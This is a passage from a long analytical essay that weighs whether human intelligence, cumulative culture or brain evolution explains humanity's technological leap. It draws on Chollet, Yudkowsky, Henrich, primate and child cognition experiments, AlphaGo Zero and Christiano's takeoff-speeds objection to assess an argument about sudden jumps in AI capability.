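François Chollet argues in a 2017 essay, quoted at length in Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI, that every mind is specialised for its own situation. The Go programs of the time, for example, could only play Go. Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. Human brains come with built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head, and he thinks human intelligence can't get started without these expectations.

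He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which he summarises as saying that no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. Coin flips show why. Suppose a coin has landed heads four times and someone has to predict the fifth flip. Of the 32 possible sequences of five flips, only two begin with four heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. If all 32 sequences are equally likely, the four heads don't help with the prediction, and neither would a thousand heads or any other pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 1996 version of the theorem, under which every learning method gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

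The theorem is correct, but it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of them are noise. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of data. A very short program can print a million heads in a row, but no program that prints a typical random string is much shorter than the string itself. Fewer than two in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

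Real-world data, by contrast, compress easily, and data from unrelated fields share some of the same simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers like the pixels of a picture, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks learned to make useful predictions. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields, including some its designers never had in mind.

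Chollet has since made a similar point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The theorem assumes an even spread over all possible problems, he notes, and the problems that arise in our universe don't fit that assumption. He still calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, but he accepts that it reaches far beyond the problems evolution posed, which is all Premise 2 needs.

### A ladder of predictors

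Yudkowsky's reply explains what "more general" can mean if no method is best at everything. He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting a coin whose bias is unknown. The rule begins by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

This is the average of all possible biases θ, each weighted by θ^M × (1 − θ)^N, the probability that a coin with that bias would have produced the flips so far. Before any flips, the formula gives one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6 for heads and 1/6 for tails, so a tail is still possible even though none has come up yet. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 0.67, for heads.

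Yudkowsky compares the rule with three other predictors. The first always gives heads a 73% chance, the second is a human, and the third is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can carry out. It considers every program that could have produced the flips and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The table shows how the four would do in the long run. The last column, on the binary digits of π, is an added example of a sequence that looks random but comes from a short program.

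| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, over and over | Binary digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% heads | Worse than guessing | Worse than guessing | Worse than guessing |
| Laplace's rule | Finds the 7% | Finds only that a third are heads | No better than guessing |
| Human | Finds roughly 7% | Predicts every flip | Usually no better than guessing |
| Solomonoff induction | Finds the 7% | Predicts every flip | Eventually predicts every digit |

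Each predictor handles more kinds of pattern than the one above it. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because none of the four beats guessing when averaged over all possible sequences. The more general predictors do better only in worlds where simple patterns are more common than chance would produce, as they are in ours. Generality also loses very little accuracy when there is no pattern to find. If the coin is fair, for example, Laplace's rule soon settles near 50%.

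The human row is the least certain. People often expect tails to be "due" after a run of heads, which is worse than any prediction Laplace's rule would give. Someone with pencil and paper can avoid the mistake by using the rule, but only because somebody worked it out and wrote it down. A person's place on the ladder therefore depends partly on what other people have already invented.

The coin example also applies to Chollet's octopus. Suppose a learner uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73/100, the same as that of the fixed rule. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, the learner's estimate will fall to about 13% after a thousand flips and just under 8% after ten thousand, while the fixed rule stays at 73%. Inborn expectations can therefore be either a head start that experience overrides or a permanent limit.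 Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which kind is built into the part of the human brain that controls movement. He thinks it matters little, because people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot by deliberate effort, just as they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

Early spaceflight supports him on deliberate effort. In June 1965 James McDivitt, the commander of Gemini 4, tried to fly up to the spent upper stage of his own rocket by pointing at it and thrusting, much as a hunter runs at an animal. He couldn't catch it, because extra speed lifts a spacecraft into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete. A pilot in low orbit who speeds up by 10 m a second to catch something ahead will be about 160 km further behind it one orbit later. McDivitt's instincts about pursuit, which work on the ground, failed in orbit. The ability to find a rule and trust it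 over instinct did carry over from the savanna to orbit. People had worked out Newton's laws without leaving the Earth, and that December the crew of Gemini 6A used manoeuvres calculated from them to come within about 30 cm of Gemini 7.

### Breadth without height

The dispute resumed in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called human generality "simply an illusion" and cited chess as evidence, saying "We suck." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that it was amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and everything else "from science to 747s". He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can learn anything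 computable given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. LeCun and his co-authors think people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots.

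Human skill is very uneven. Chollet points out that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points by eye but poor at finding the longest one, and that they can find their way around in three dimensions but not in four. Some blind people learn to get about by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though far less precisely than bats, which evolved to use sonar. People usually seem able to learn tasks that selection never rewarded, but only to a level that is poor compared with that of a specialist species. In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo says that evolution has optimised human brains "very little for doing science", which suggests that the same is true of physics and engineering, where there is no specialist species to compare us with.

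None of this weakens premise 2. Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Read literally, that is false, because people have flown to the Moon. If the range is wide enough to include Moon flights, then a mind "specialised" for it is about as general as Yudkowsky says humans are. Both sides agree that the brain can solve only a tiny fraction of all computable problems, and that building jet airliners is among the problems it can solve. They disagree mostly about what "general" means, although that disagreement matters for what AI developers should try to build.

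The astronauts' experience better shows how far human ability extends. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that human problem-solving is broad enough to keep working where there is no air. That may be true of reasoning, but an unprotected person in a vacuum passes out within about 15 seconds. Before he landed on the Moon, Neil Armstrong practised in a jet-powered trainer whose engine carried five-sixths of its weight to imitate lunar gravity, and in May 1968 he had to eject from one. Astronauts also had difficulty judging distances on the Moon. In February 1971 Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell of Apollo 14 set out on foot for the rim of Cone crater and turned back without finding it, though later photographs suggest that they got within about 30 m. They had learned to judge distance on Earth with the help of haze, trees and houses, which the Moon lacks.

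### Feathers and rockets

In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term "exaptation" for a trait that selection favoured for one use and that later served another. Feathers are the textbook example. Dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display, and some of their descendants used them to fly.

Spaceflight fits this description loosely. The trait would be the human capacity for reasoning, and the new use would be rocketry. But Gould and Vrba's definition is stricter, covering only traits whose new use helps their owners survive or reproduce. There is no sign that rocket engineers have more children than other people. After animals began to fly, selection also reshaped their feathers, and the flight feathers of modern birds have a narrow, stiff leading edge. Selection had no time to adapt human reasoning to rocketry in a similar way,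 because the Moon landing came only 43 years after Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket.

The human hand may be a closer comparison. Its strong grip possibly evolved along with toolmaking, and it now holds a tennis racket very well, largely because manufacturers design rackets to fit hands. People similarly fitted rocketry to the human mind. They turned trajectories into equations that could be worked out a line at a time, and divided a flight to the Moon into checklists. The human brain seems able to solve such a wide range of problems partly because people turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones.

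An exaptation need not be general. Feathers, for example, are good for warmth, display and flight, but little else. The better evidence for a general ability is the number of things people do that selection never rewarded, from vaccines and calculus to surrealist painting. It would be an odd coincidence if each depended on a separate trait. But a few abilities used in many combinations could explain the list as well as a single one, and no evidence from the Moon landing decides between them. Premise 2 is therefore safe if it means "one general ability or a few", but the claim that there is exactly one is doubtful.

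### Learning rocketry and inventing it

People who can learn rocketry could not necessarily work it out untaught. Every engineer on the Apollo programme had spent years studying mathematics and physics that other people had worked out. Yudkowsky grants this point in his reply to Chollet, using Go as his example. Human masters grow up playing stronger players and studying old games, and he would not expect even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, to beat a professional of the lowest rank. He adds that the program AlphaGo Zero went from nothing to far above human level in three days of playing against itself, so the need for teachers may have more to do with human brains than with intelligence in general.

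Humanity as a whole, however, began as foragers and eventually built the Saturn V without outside help. As Yudkowsky says, "we didn't learn from aliens". No individual forager could have done this, and Chollet would say that is because most human intelligence lies in civilisation and not in the brain.

The ability to learn rocketry is far older than rockets. People from every part of the world become engineers if someone teaches them, including people whose ancestors separated at least 50,000 years ago. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had this ability. On that account, human brains were general enough for spaceflight tens of thousands of years before it happened. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, allows that Homo sapiens has made "some significant progress" in its 200,000 years or so, and that a simulated population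 of quite average people would make discoveries faster if it were larger and ran at a higher speed. Both changes would affect the pace of discovery without making anyone's mind more general.

Yudkowsky warns Chollet that proving a learner needs some experience does not prove that it needs a lot, or that learning must take three decades rather than three days. The same warning applies to anyone who expects a general learner to be quick. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule needs about 200 flips to get close to that figure, which takes two centuries at one flip a year but less than four minutes at one flip a second.

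## Whether brains or accumulated culture took humans to the Moon

Some people credit the Moon landing to the human brain, because it evolved on the African savannah and still coped with a place that has no air, water or food, which nothing in its past had prepared it for. Others credit what the engineers had learned over years of preparation, which they think had little to do with the savannah. The engineers had studied calculus and metallurgy from textbooks, and Wernher von Braun, who headed the centre that developed the Saturn V, had already built the V-2.

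Premise 3, that general ability caused the break more than anything else, requires something close to the view that changes in the brain took humans to the Moon. The rival explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Which explanation is right affects the forecast for AI. If a modest change in the brain was enough, a modest change in an AI system might be enough too. If humans got there mostly by building up knowledge, the speed of a similar advance in AI depends on how long it takes to build up that knowledge.

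### Explorers, kayaks and cassava

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans are not especially good at surviving by intelligence alone, and much of his evidence comes from explorers who starved in places where other people lived comfortably.

In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills, on their way back from crossing Australia, ran short of food at Cooper Creek. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers learned to gather it themselves. But raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they seem to have skipped some of the steps that made it safe. Wills wrote in his journal that he was wasting away although he had plenty of nardoo to eat. He and Burke died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

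Burke and Wills lacked a recipe that their hosts had, and there is no reason to think they were less intelligent. But their failure to discover it during a few weeks of starvation is a poor measure of what a healthy group could discover in ten years.

A loss of knowledge in north-west Greenland is better evidence, because the people and their surroundings stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and went without them for about forty years, even though all three would have brought in food. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them.

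Henrich's explanation of such losses is partly mathematical. In a model he published in 2004, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better by luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these lucky few. The best practitioner's skill changes in each generation by

β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

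where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. If α is eight times β, skill grows once there are more than about 1,700 learners and decays with fewer. If the craft is a little harder and α is nine times β, it takes about 4,550.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. A population of that size would keep the easier craft in the example and lose the harder one, and archaeological evidence suggests that Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Some archaeologists instead think that Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and other game provided more food for the effort, and the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size poorly predicts how complex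 foragers' tools are. Experiments give the general idea some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 overview, says that solutions are more likely to improve from one round of participants to the next in larger or partly connected groups.

The model has the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky and Soares's fission example, in this case between losing knowledge and accumulating it. A population can cross this threshold without any change in anyone's brain.

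Henrich also describes techniques that work although nobody who uses them knows why. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape it, grate it, wash it, leave the solids for two days and then bake them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the small amounts of cyanide left would cause harm over years. A clever cook who skipped the seemingly pointless steps to save hours of work would therefore slowly poison her family.

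Rocketry can't have depended on that kind of tradition alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying without understanding works only while circumstances stay the same, and that adapting a technique to a new setting often requires knowing why it worked. There was no traditional way of landing on the Moon, so engineers worked out the descent from Newton's laws, which hold there too. But they didn't understand everything they built. The Saturn V's F-1 engines tended to develop violent pressure waves that could destroy them, and engineers had no theory that showed how to prevent this. They set off small bombs inside running engines to trigger the waves, and tried one arrangement of metal baffles after another, over some 2,000 full-scale tests, until the waves died down by themselves.

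### Toddlers and apes

To find out what lets humans accumulate knowledge, psychologists have given the same tests to children and apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution.

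The children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. In one task, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. According to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the children followed the example, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

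The children did better on the social tasks but not on the physical ones, which suggests that human brains are not simply better at everything. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, which develop early and give children access to the knowledge of their group. On that view, the decisive inherited change was in the ability to learn from other people, and the rest of human ability grew out of what people learned this way.

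*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes, however, that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so their tie with toddlers is weak evidence about adults. The physical tasks may also have been too easy to show the benefits of a large brain. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than chimpanzees but did about as well as the apes, so the tests are unlikely to measure the ability that Yudkowsky has in mind.

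### The puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked directly for cumulative culture in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave animals and children a box that opened in three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win bigger and better stickers.

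| | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| One group of capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 35 children aged 3 and 4 in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 4 | 15 |

The researchers also trained one chimpanzee in each of four more groups to open all three stages, but this helped the others very little. The children, by contrast, gave each other instructions such as "push that button there", copied one another's movements, and on 215 occasions gave away stickers they had won. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or a gift or had mostly copied what they saw. None of this was true of seven of the eight children who made no progress.

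Dean and colleagues took this as strong evidence that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible. But they had not tested any children alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for 20 minutes each. They found that children could reach the last stage without help, so the box didn't require cumulative culture in the strict sense.

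This changes how the experiment bears on premise 3. If children working alone can do in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees managed in 30 hours, part of their advantage may lie in solving the problem itself, which favours brains. But culture could also explain that advantage, since a British four-year-old has already used hundreds of buttons and dials. The chimpanzee specialist Victoria Horner raised another doubt in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. The animals were working for food and the children for stickers, and she wondered whether the children would have been as easy-going if the reward had been sweets.

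Young children are not reliable inventors either. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that children given an open-ended construction task failed to build on one another's work. Whatever children inherit, they need many years of growing up among other people before they add much to what those people know.

### Better wheels without better theories

The engineers in the F-1 tests improved something they only partly understood. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether technology in general can improve that way. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the axle help the wheel gather speed, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to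 the next student in a chain of five.

The wheels got faster along the chains, but the students' understanding of the physics did not improve. Later students were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would win. Letting students also pass on written theories didn't help, because they tended to pass on a theory about one of the two effects, and their successors then neglected the other.

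If that result holds for technology in general, a population could make a great deal of progress with little individual insight, but other researchers doubt that it does. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a later experiment with the same set-up in which understanding did lead to faster improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the participants in all the wheel experiments had learned basic physics at school, so they all started with some relevant knowledge. The task was also simple, with only four adjustable weights. Students who vary the weights more or less at random and keep the best result will make progress, whereas random changes to the design of a Saturn V, which has several million parts, would nearly always make it worse.

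Even the importance of teaching is uncertain. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) had chains of people make baskets for carrying rice out of everyday materials. Some people were taught, some could watch their predecessors, and some could only examine finished baskets. Along the chains, the baskets came to hold more rice in all three groups, though teaching made them sturdier. People who only examined an old basket could apparently see how it worked and improve on it, which takes some of the reasoning central to the brain-based explanation.

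### Culture in other animals

If culture took humans to the Moon, why has it taken no other species anywhere comparable? Researchers used to answer that only human culture accumulates, but that answer has become harder to defend. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reviews the work of the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for over thirty years. He argued that local techniques for cracking nuts and digging out underground honey look like additions to simpler skills that more chimpanzees share. Nobody saw these additions happen, so the history is an inference.

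Two experiments from 2024 give more direct evidence. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts if they picked up a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None worked it out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned from them. Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees with no trained bee to watch didn't open a two-step box in up to 24 days. When the researchers trained some bees to open it, some others learned by watching them. Chimpanzees and even bees can learn from others what they don't discover on their own, but in both experiments humans had to teach the solution to the first animals.

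Chimpanzees also tend to stick with a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way of opening a box and then saw a quicker one. Only a small minority switched at first, but most did once the researchers had made the old method far less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom switched to the better method after seeing it.

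Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is distinctive in being open-ended, whereas accumulation also occurs in other animals. Leafcutter ants, for example, have been farming and improving fungus for millions of years, with each young queen carrying a piece of fungus from her colony when she leaves to found another. But the ants' tradition stays within fungus farming, while human traditions seem to have no such limit. Morgan and Feldman think this is because people can hold long sequences of nested steps in mind, so almost any procedure can become part of another.

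A Moon flight is one of the clearest cases of nested steps. Their proposal also fits neither reading neatly, because the capacity they describe belongs to the individual mind but matters mainly because it affects what people can pass on.

### Bigger brains and stone tools

The fossil and archaeological record can show whether larger brains or accumulated culture came first. Brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the distinct steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites covering 3.3 million years. They compared these counts with those for the simplest techniques, which took one to six steps and included those used by other primates and by first-time toolmakers with no teacher. The brain sizes in the table are approximate.

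| Years ago | Typical hominin brain | Steps in making a stone tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 400 to 800 cm³ | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 550 to 1,200 cm³ | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 | 1,100 to 1,500 cm³ | 5 to 18 |

For most of this time, hominins made tools that a single untaught person might have invented. Paige and Perreault date the start of cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago, when toolmaking began to take more steps than anything in the comparison. Brains had already more than doubled in size by then. Taken at face value, this order suggests that inherited change came before accumulation. But wooden tools, cooking methods and knowledge of plants leave few traces, and Paige and Perreault accept that hominins may have accumulated those much earlier. Brain size alone is also an unreliable guide to ability, since *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the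 Indonesian island of Flores, made stone tools with a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's.

The later part of the record is much harder to explain by brain evolution. People had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, writing began about 5,000 years ago, and the first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926. The delay is shorter if brain shape matters as well as size. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the rounded shape of the modern brain emerged gradually and was complete between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and the brain's wiring may have changed along with its shape. Even then, tens of thousands of years passed before farming began. The climate may explain some of this, since farming would have been very difficult in the cold and unstable conditions before about 11,700 years ago.

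Human history after the climate settled gives some support to the case for brains. People in the Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia until 1492, but they independently domesticated crops and built cities, and in Mesoamerica they invented writing and a symbol for zero. Similar inventions in unconnected places suggest that human minds tend to produce them when conditions allow, and that cumulative culture is not a single lucky accident.

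### Apes in human homes

If culture were all that mattered, an ape raised in human culture should pick up much of it. Several families and laboratories have tried this. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned some everyday tasks sooner than he did but never began to speak. Viki, a chimpanzee raised in another couple's home in the 1940s and 1950s, learned to say about four words after long training.

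Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025, went furthest. He learned to communicate with symbols on a keyboard, and he correctly carried out 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. After the archaeologist Nicholas Toth showed him how to strike sharp flakes from a stone, Kanzi made his own and used them to cut a rope. But the girl went on to speak in full sentences, as children do, while Kanzi's language stayed near a two-year-old's level for the rest of his life. His flakes were also cruder than the ones hominins made more than two million years ago.

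The strongest evidence for premise 3 comes from apes that lived in human homes. They had access to human culture but could absorb only a little of it, so something inherited must have changed before culture could make a Moon landing possible.

The change may not have been an improvement in reasoning. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) describes a proposal by the psychologist Christian Kliesch that much of the difference begins in infancy. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore for itself, while a human baby can't and spends months watching what its carers do. If Kliesch is right, slow muscular development made human infants into social learners, and the habit lasted for life. Being raised by people would not give an ape this long period of watching, because it would still develop on an ape's schedule.

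Learning from others may also have made individuals better at solving problems on their own. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals from two closely related species under the same conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. This is consistent with the idea that species whose members have more chances to learn from one another evolve greater general intelligence. The comparison involves only two species, which differ in other ways too. But if the same thing happened in hominins, then even if human brains explain the Moon landing, culture was one of the causes of those brains.

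### What the growth of the brain implies

In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky also argues that the benefit of a little extra brain must have kept rising as hominins evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's large head makes birth dangerous. Selection will enlarge such an organ only while the benefit of a little more tissue outweighs these disadvantages. If nothing else had changed, hominin brains would have reached some size and stopped growing, but they kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky suggests that the brain's "software", meaning the way its circuits process information, was improving and could make better use of each added piece.

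This is evidence against the idea that intelligence soon runs into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. But the benefit could have kept rising for other reasons. Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and a larger brain might have done so by helping its owner outwit rivals. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes this as one of the two main explanations for the runaway growth of hominin brains. In such a contest, every family gains from being slightly cleverer than its neighbours, even if the group as a whole achieves little.

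The other explanation is that culture made larger brains more useful. Every useful technique that a group preserves raises the value of a brain that can learn and remember it. Large brains may also have become easier to fuel, since cooked food yields more energy for less digestion. Yudkowsky's inference is sound as far as it goes, but both explanations predict rising returns to larger brains.

### Chollet's civilisation and AlphaGo Zero

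François Chollet takes the cultural explanation further than Henrich does. In the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky answered, he says that a smart human who grows up in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain in books, tools and institutions. In his view, civilisation does the real problem-solving, and individual brains are parts of that system. He infers that no single AI could outpace the system, because it too would be only one part.

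Yudkowsky agrees that children need other people to develop normally, but he denies that this shows the intelligence is in those people rather than in the child's brain. Eyesight also needs light in early childhood to develop, but the ability to see isn't stored in the light. Ancestral children always had light and company, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them.

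Yudkowsky's main reply is AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. Go has the features Chollet attributes to intelligence in general. Human skill at it rests on thousands of years of play, with teachers, schools and records of old games. AlphaGo Zero used none of that. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky concludes that a civilisation's achievements in a field set no upper limit on what a single system can do, and he asks why scientific reasoning should be different.

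Go is an unusually favourable test, however. Its rules are short and exact, a computer can tell who has won, and a simulated game is a real game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days, while a person who played five a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. The program could replace inherited knowledge with experience only because it could simulate games so quickly. Rocket engineers could not gain experience this way, because each of the 2,000 tests of the F-1 used a real engine, fuel and test stand.

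Protein folding, which Yudkowsky mentions as something a superhuman AI might master, has turned out to be a mixed case. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier method. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. AlphaFold 2 went well beyond what people could do in that field, but it started from their accumulated results because it couldn't generate a few million results of its own each day.

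Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by playing itself. He encircled stones in a way that a human opponent would have noticed. Another program had found this tactic by searching for weaknesses in KataGo.

Yudkowsky's second example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won in 1999 against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with advice from four strong young players. "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently," Yudkowsky comments. That is true of chess, where a crowd has to agree on one move at a time, but a Moon flight can be split into engines, guidance, spacesuits and thousands of other jobs that people can do at the same time. Kasparov had also learned from more than a century of published games, so his win hardly shows that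 individual ability beats accumulated culture.

AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can outpace a civilisation. It does not show how fast a system could do so in fields where knowledge comes from slow and expensive experiments.

### Two comparisons

Whether brains or culture took humans to the Moon depends on whom one compares with the astronauts. The brain explains the gap between the astronauts and an ape living in a human home, since the ape has a similar chance to learn from people but a different brain. Culture explains the gap between the astronauts and a forager of 50,000 years ago, who had much the same brain but a different education. Dividing the credit into percentages makes no more sense than asking how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

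Premise 3 has to explain the break in premise 1, and the best-supported break in the historical record is the faster rise in altitude records after 1783. People with modern brains had existed for at least tens of thousands of years by then, so modern brains alone can't explain why the change came in that century. The premise explains the gap between humans and other species much better. That gap required some inherited difference, though nobody knows whether it was stronger reasoning, closer attention to other people, a capacity for long sequences of steps, or some mixture.

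A small inherited change may still have been decisive if it took hominins across a threshold. Suppose a group forgets slightly more than it discovers, so that its knowledge slowly shrinks. A slightly better memory, or a slightly stronger urge to teach, could make that knowledge grow instead, just as a 2% difference does for the neutrons in the fission example. This version of premise 3 fits the evidence best, and it makes the brain and culture equally essential. But the thousand generations in the fission example would take humans about 25,000 years, and nobody living through them would notice a jump.

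## Whether AI development resembles natural selection closely enough

A small inherited change may have taken hominins across a threshold, but that is a reason to expect something similar in AI only if AI develops in roughly the way hominins did. Premise 4 is that it does, in the respects that matter. Natural selection and the training of a neural network are both forms of optimisation, and both can produce something that nobody understands in detail. But AI developers, unlike natural selection, have aims and can plan ahead. It is hard to tell which of these similarities and differences affect how suddenly ability rises.

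### Christiano's changing target

The best-known objection to premise 4 is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 post that also contains his doubling test. He accepts that humans have vastly more effect on the world than chimpanzees do, although human brains are only a few times larger. But he argues that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". On his account, selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at finding fruit, climbing, and dealing with rivals and allies, and skill at inventing tools or passing on knowledge made little difference to how many offspring they left.

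An ability that has been under little selection pressure may be easy to improve, much as a beginner gains more from a week's practice than a professional does. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made apes far better at technology, but little selection pressure for them. When conditions changed in the hominin line and such skills became more useful, selection favoured the easy improvements and technological ability rose quickly. The skills that selection had favoured all along improved much more smoothly. Christiano thinks humans are clearly better than chimpanzees even at what chimpanzees do, but by a far less striking margin than at technology.

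AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make the easy improvements as they go. On this view, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be worth a lot of money, and people would see it coming. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defends the objection, compares the hominin case to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity. The student learns algebra fast after years of mathematics for physics, so their measured ability at algebra would jump even though their ability at physics would not.

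Christiano's explanation weakens the evidence for jumps even if it is only fairly likely to be true. The rapid rise of hominins is no surprise if intelligence tends to rise in jumps, but it could also have happened without that tendency, because selection began to favour something new. If we give this explanation a 50% chance before looking at the evidence, the rapid rise is at most twice as likely with a tendency to jump as without one. Someone who initially gave jumps a 20% probability should then raise it to no more than 33%. If the explanation had only a 10% chance, the limit would be 71%.

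Yudkowsky first replied in 2018 that he could not see how the objection answered the remark "Gosh hominids sure got better at that quickly". In 2021 he argued more fully that natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't add very many in a few million years. If humans gained so many abilities in that time, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be enough to produce them all. That is a fact about how minds can be built, and it holds whatever selection favoured.

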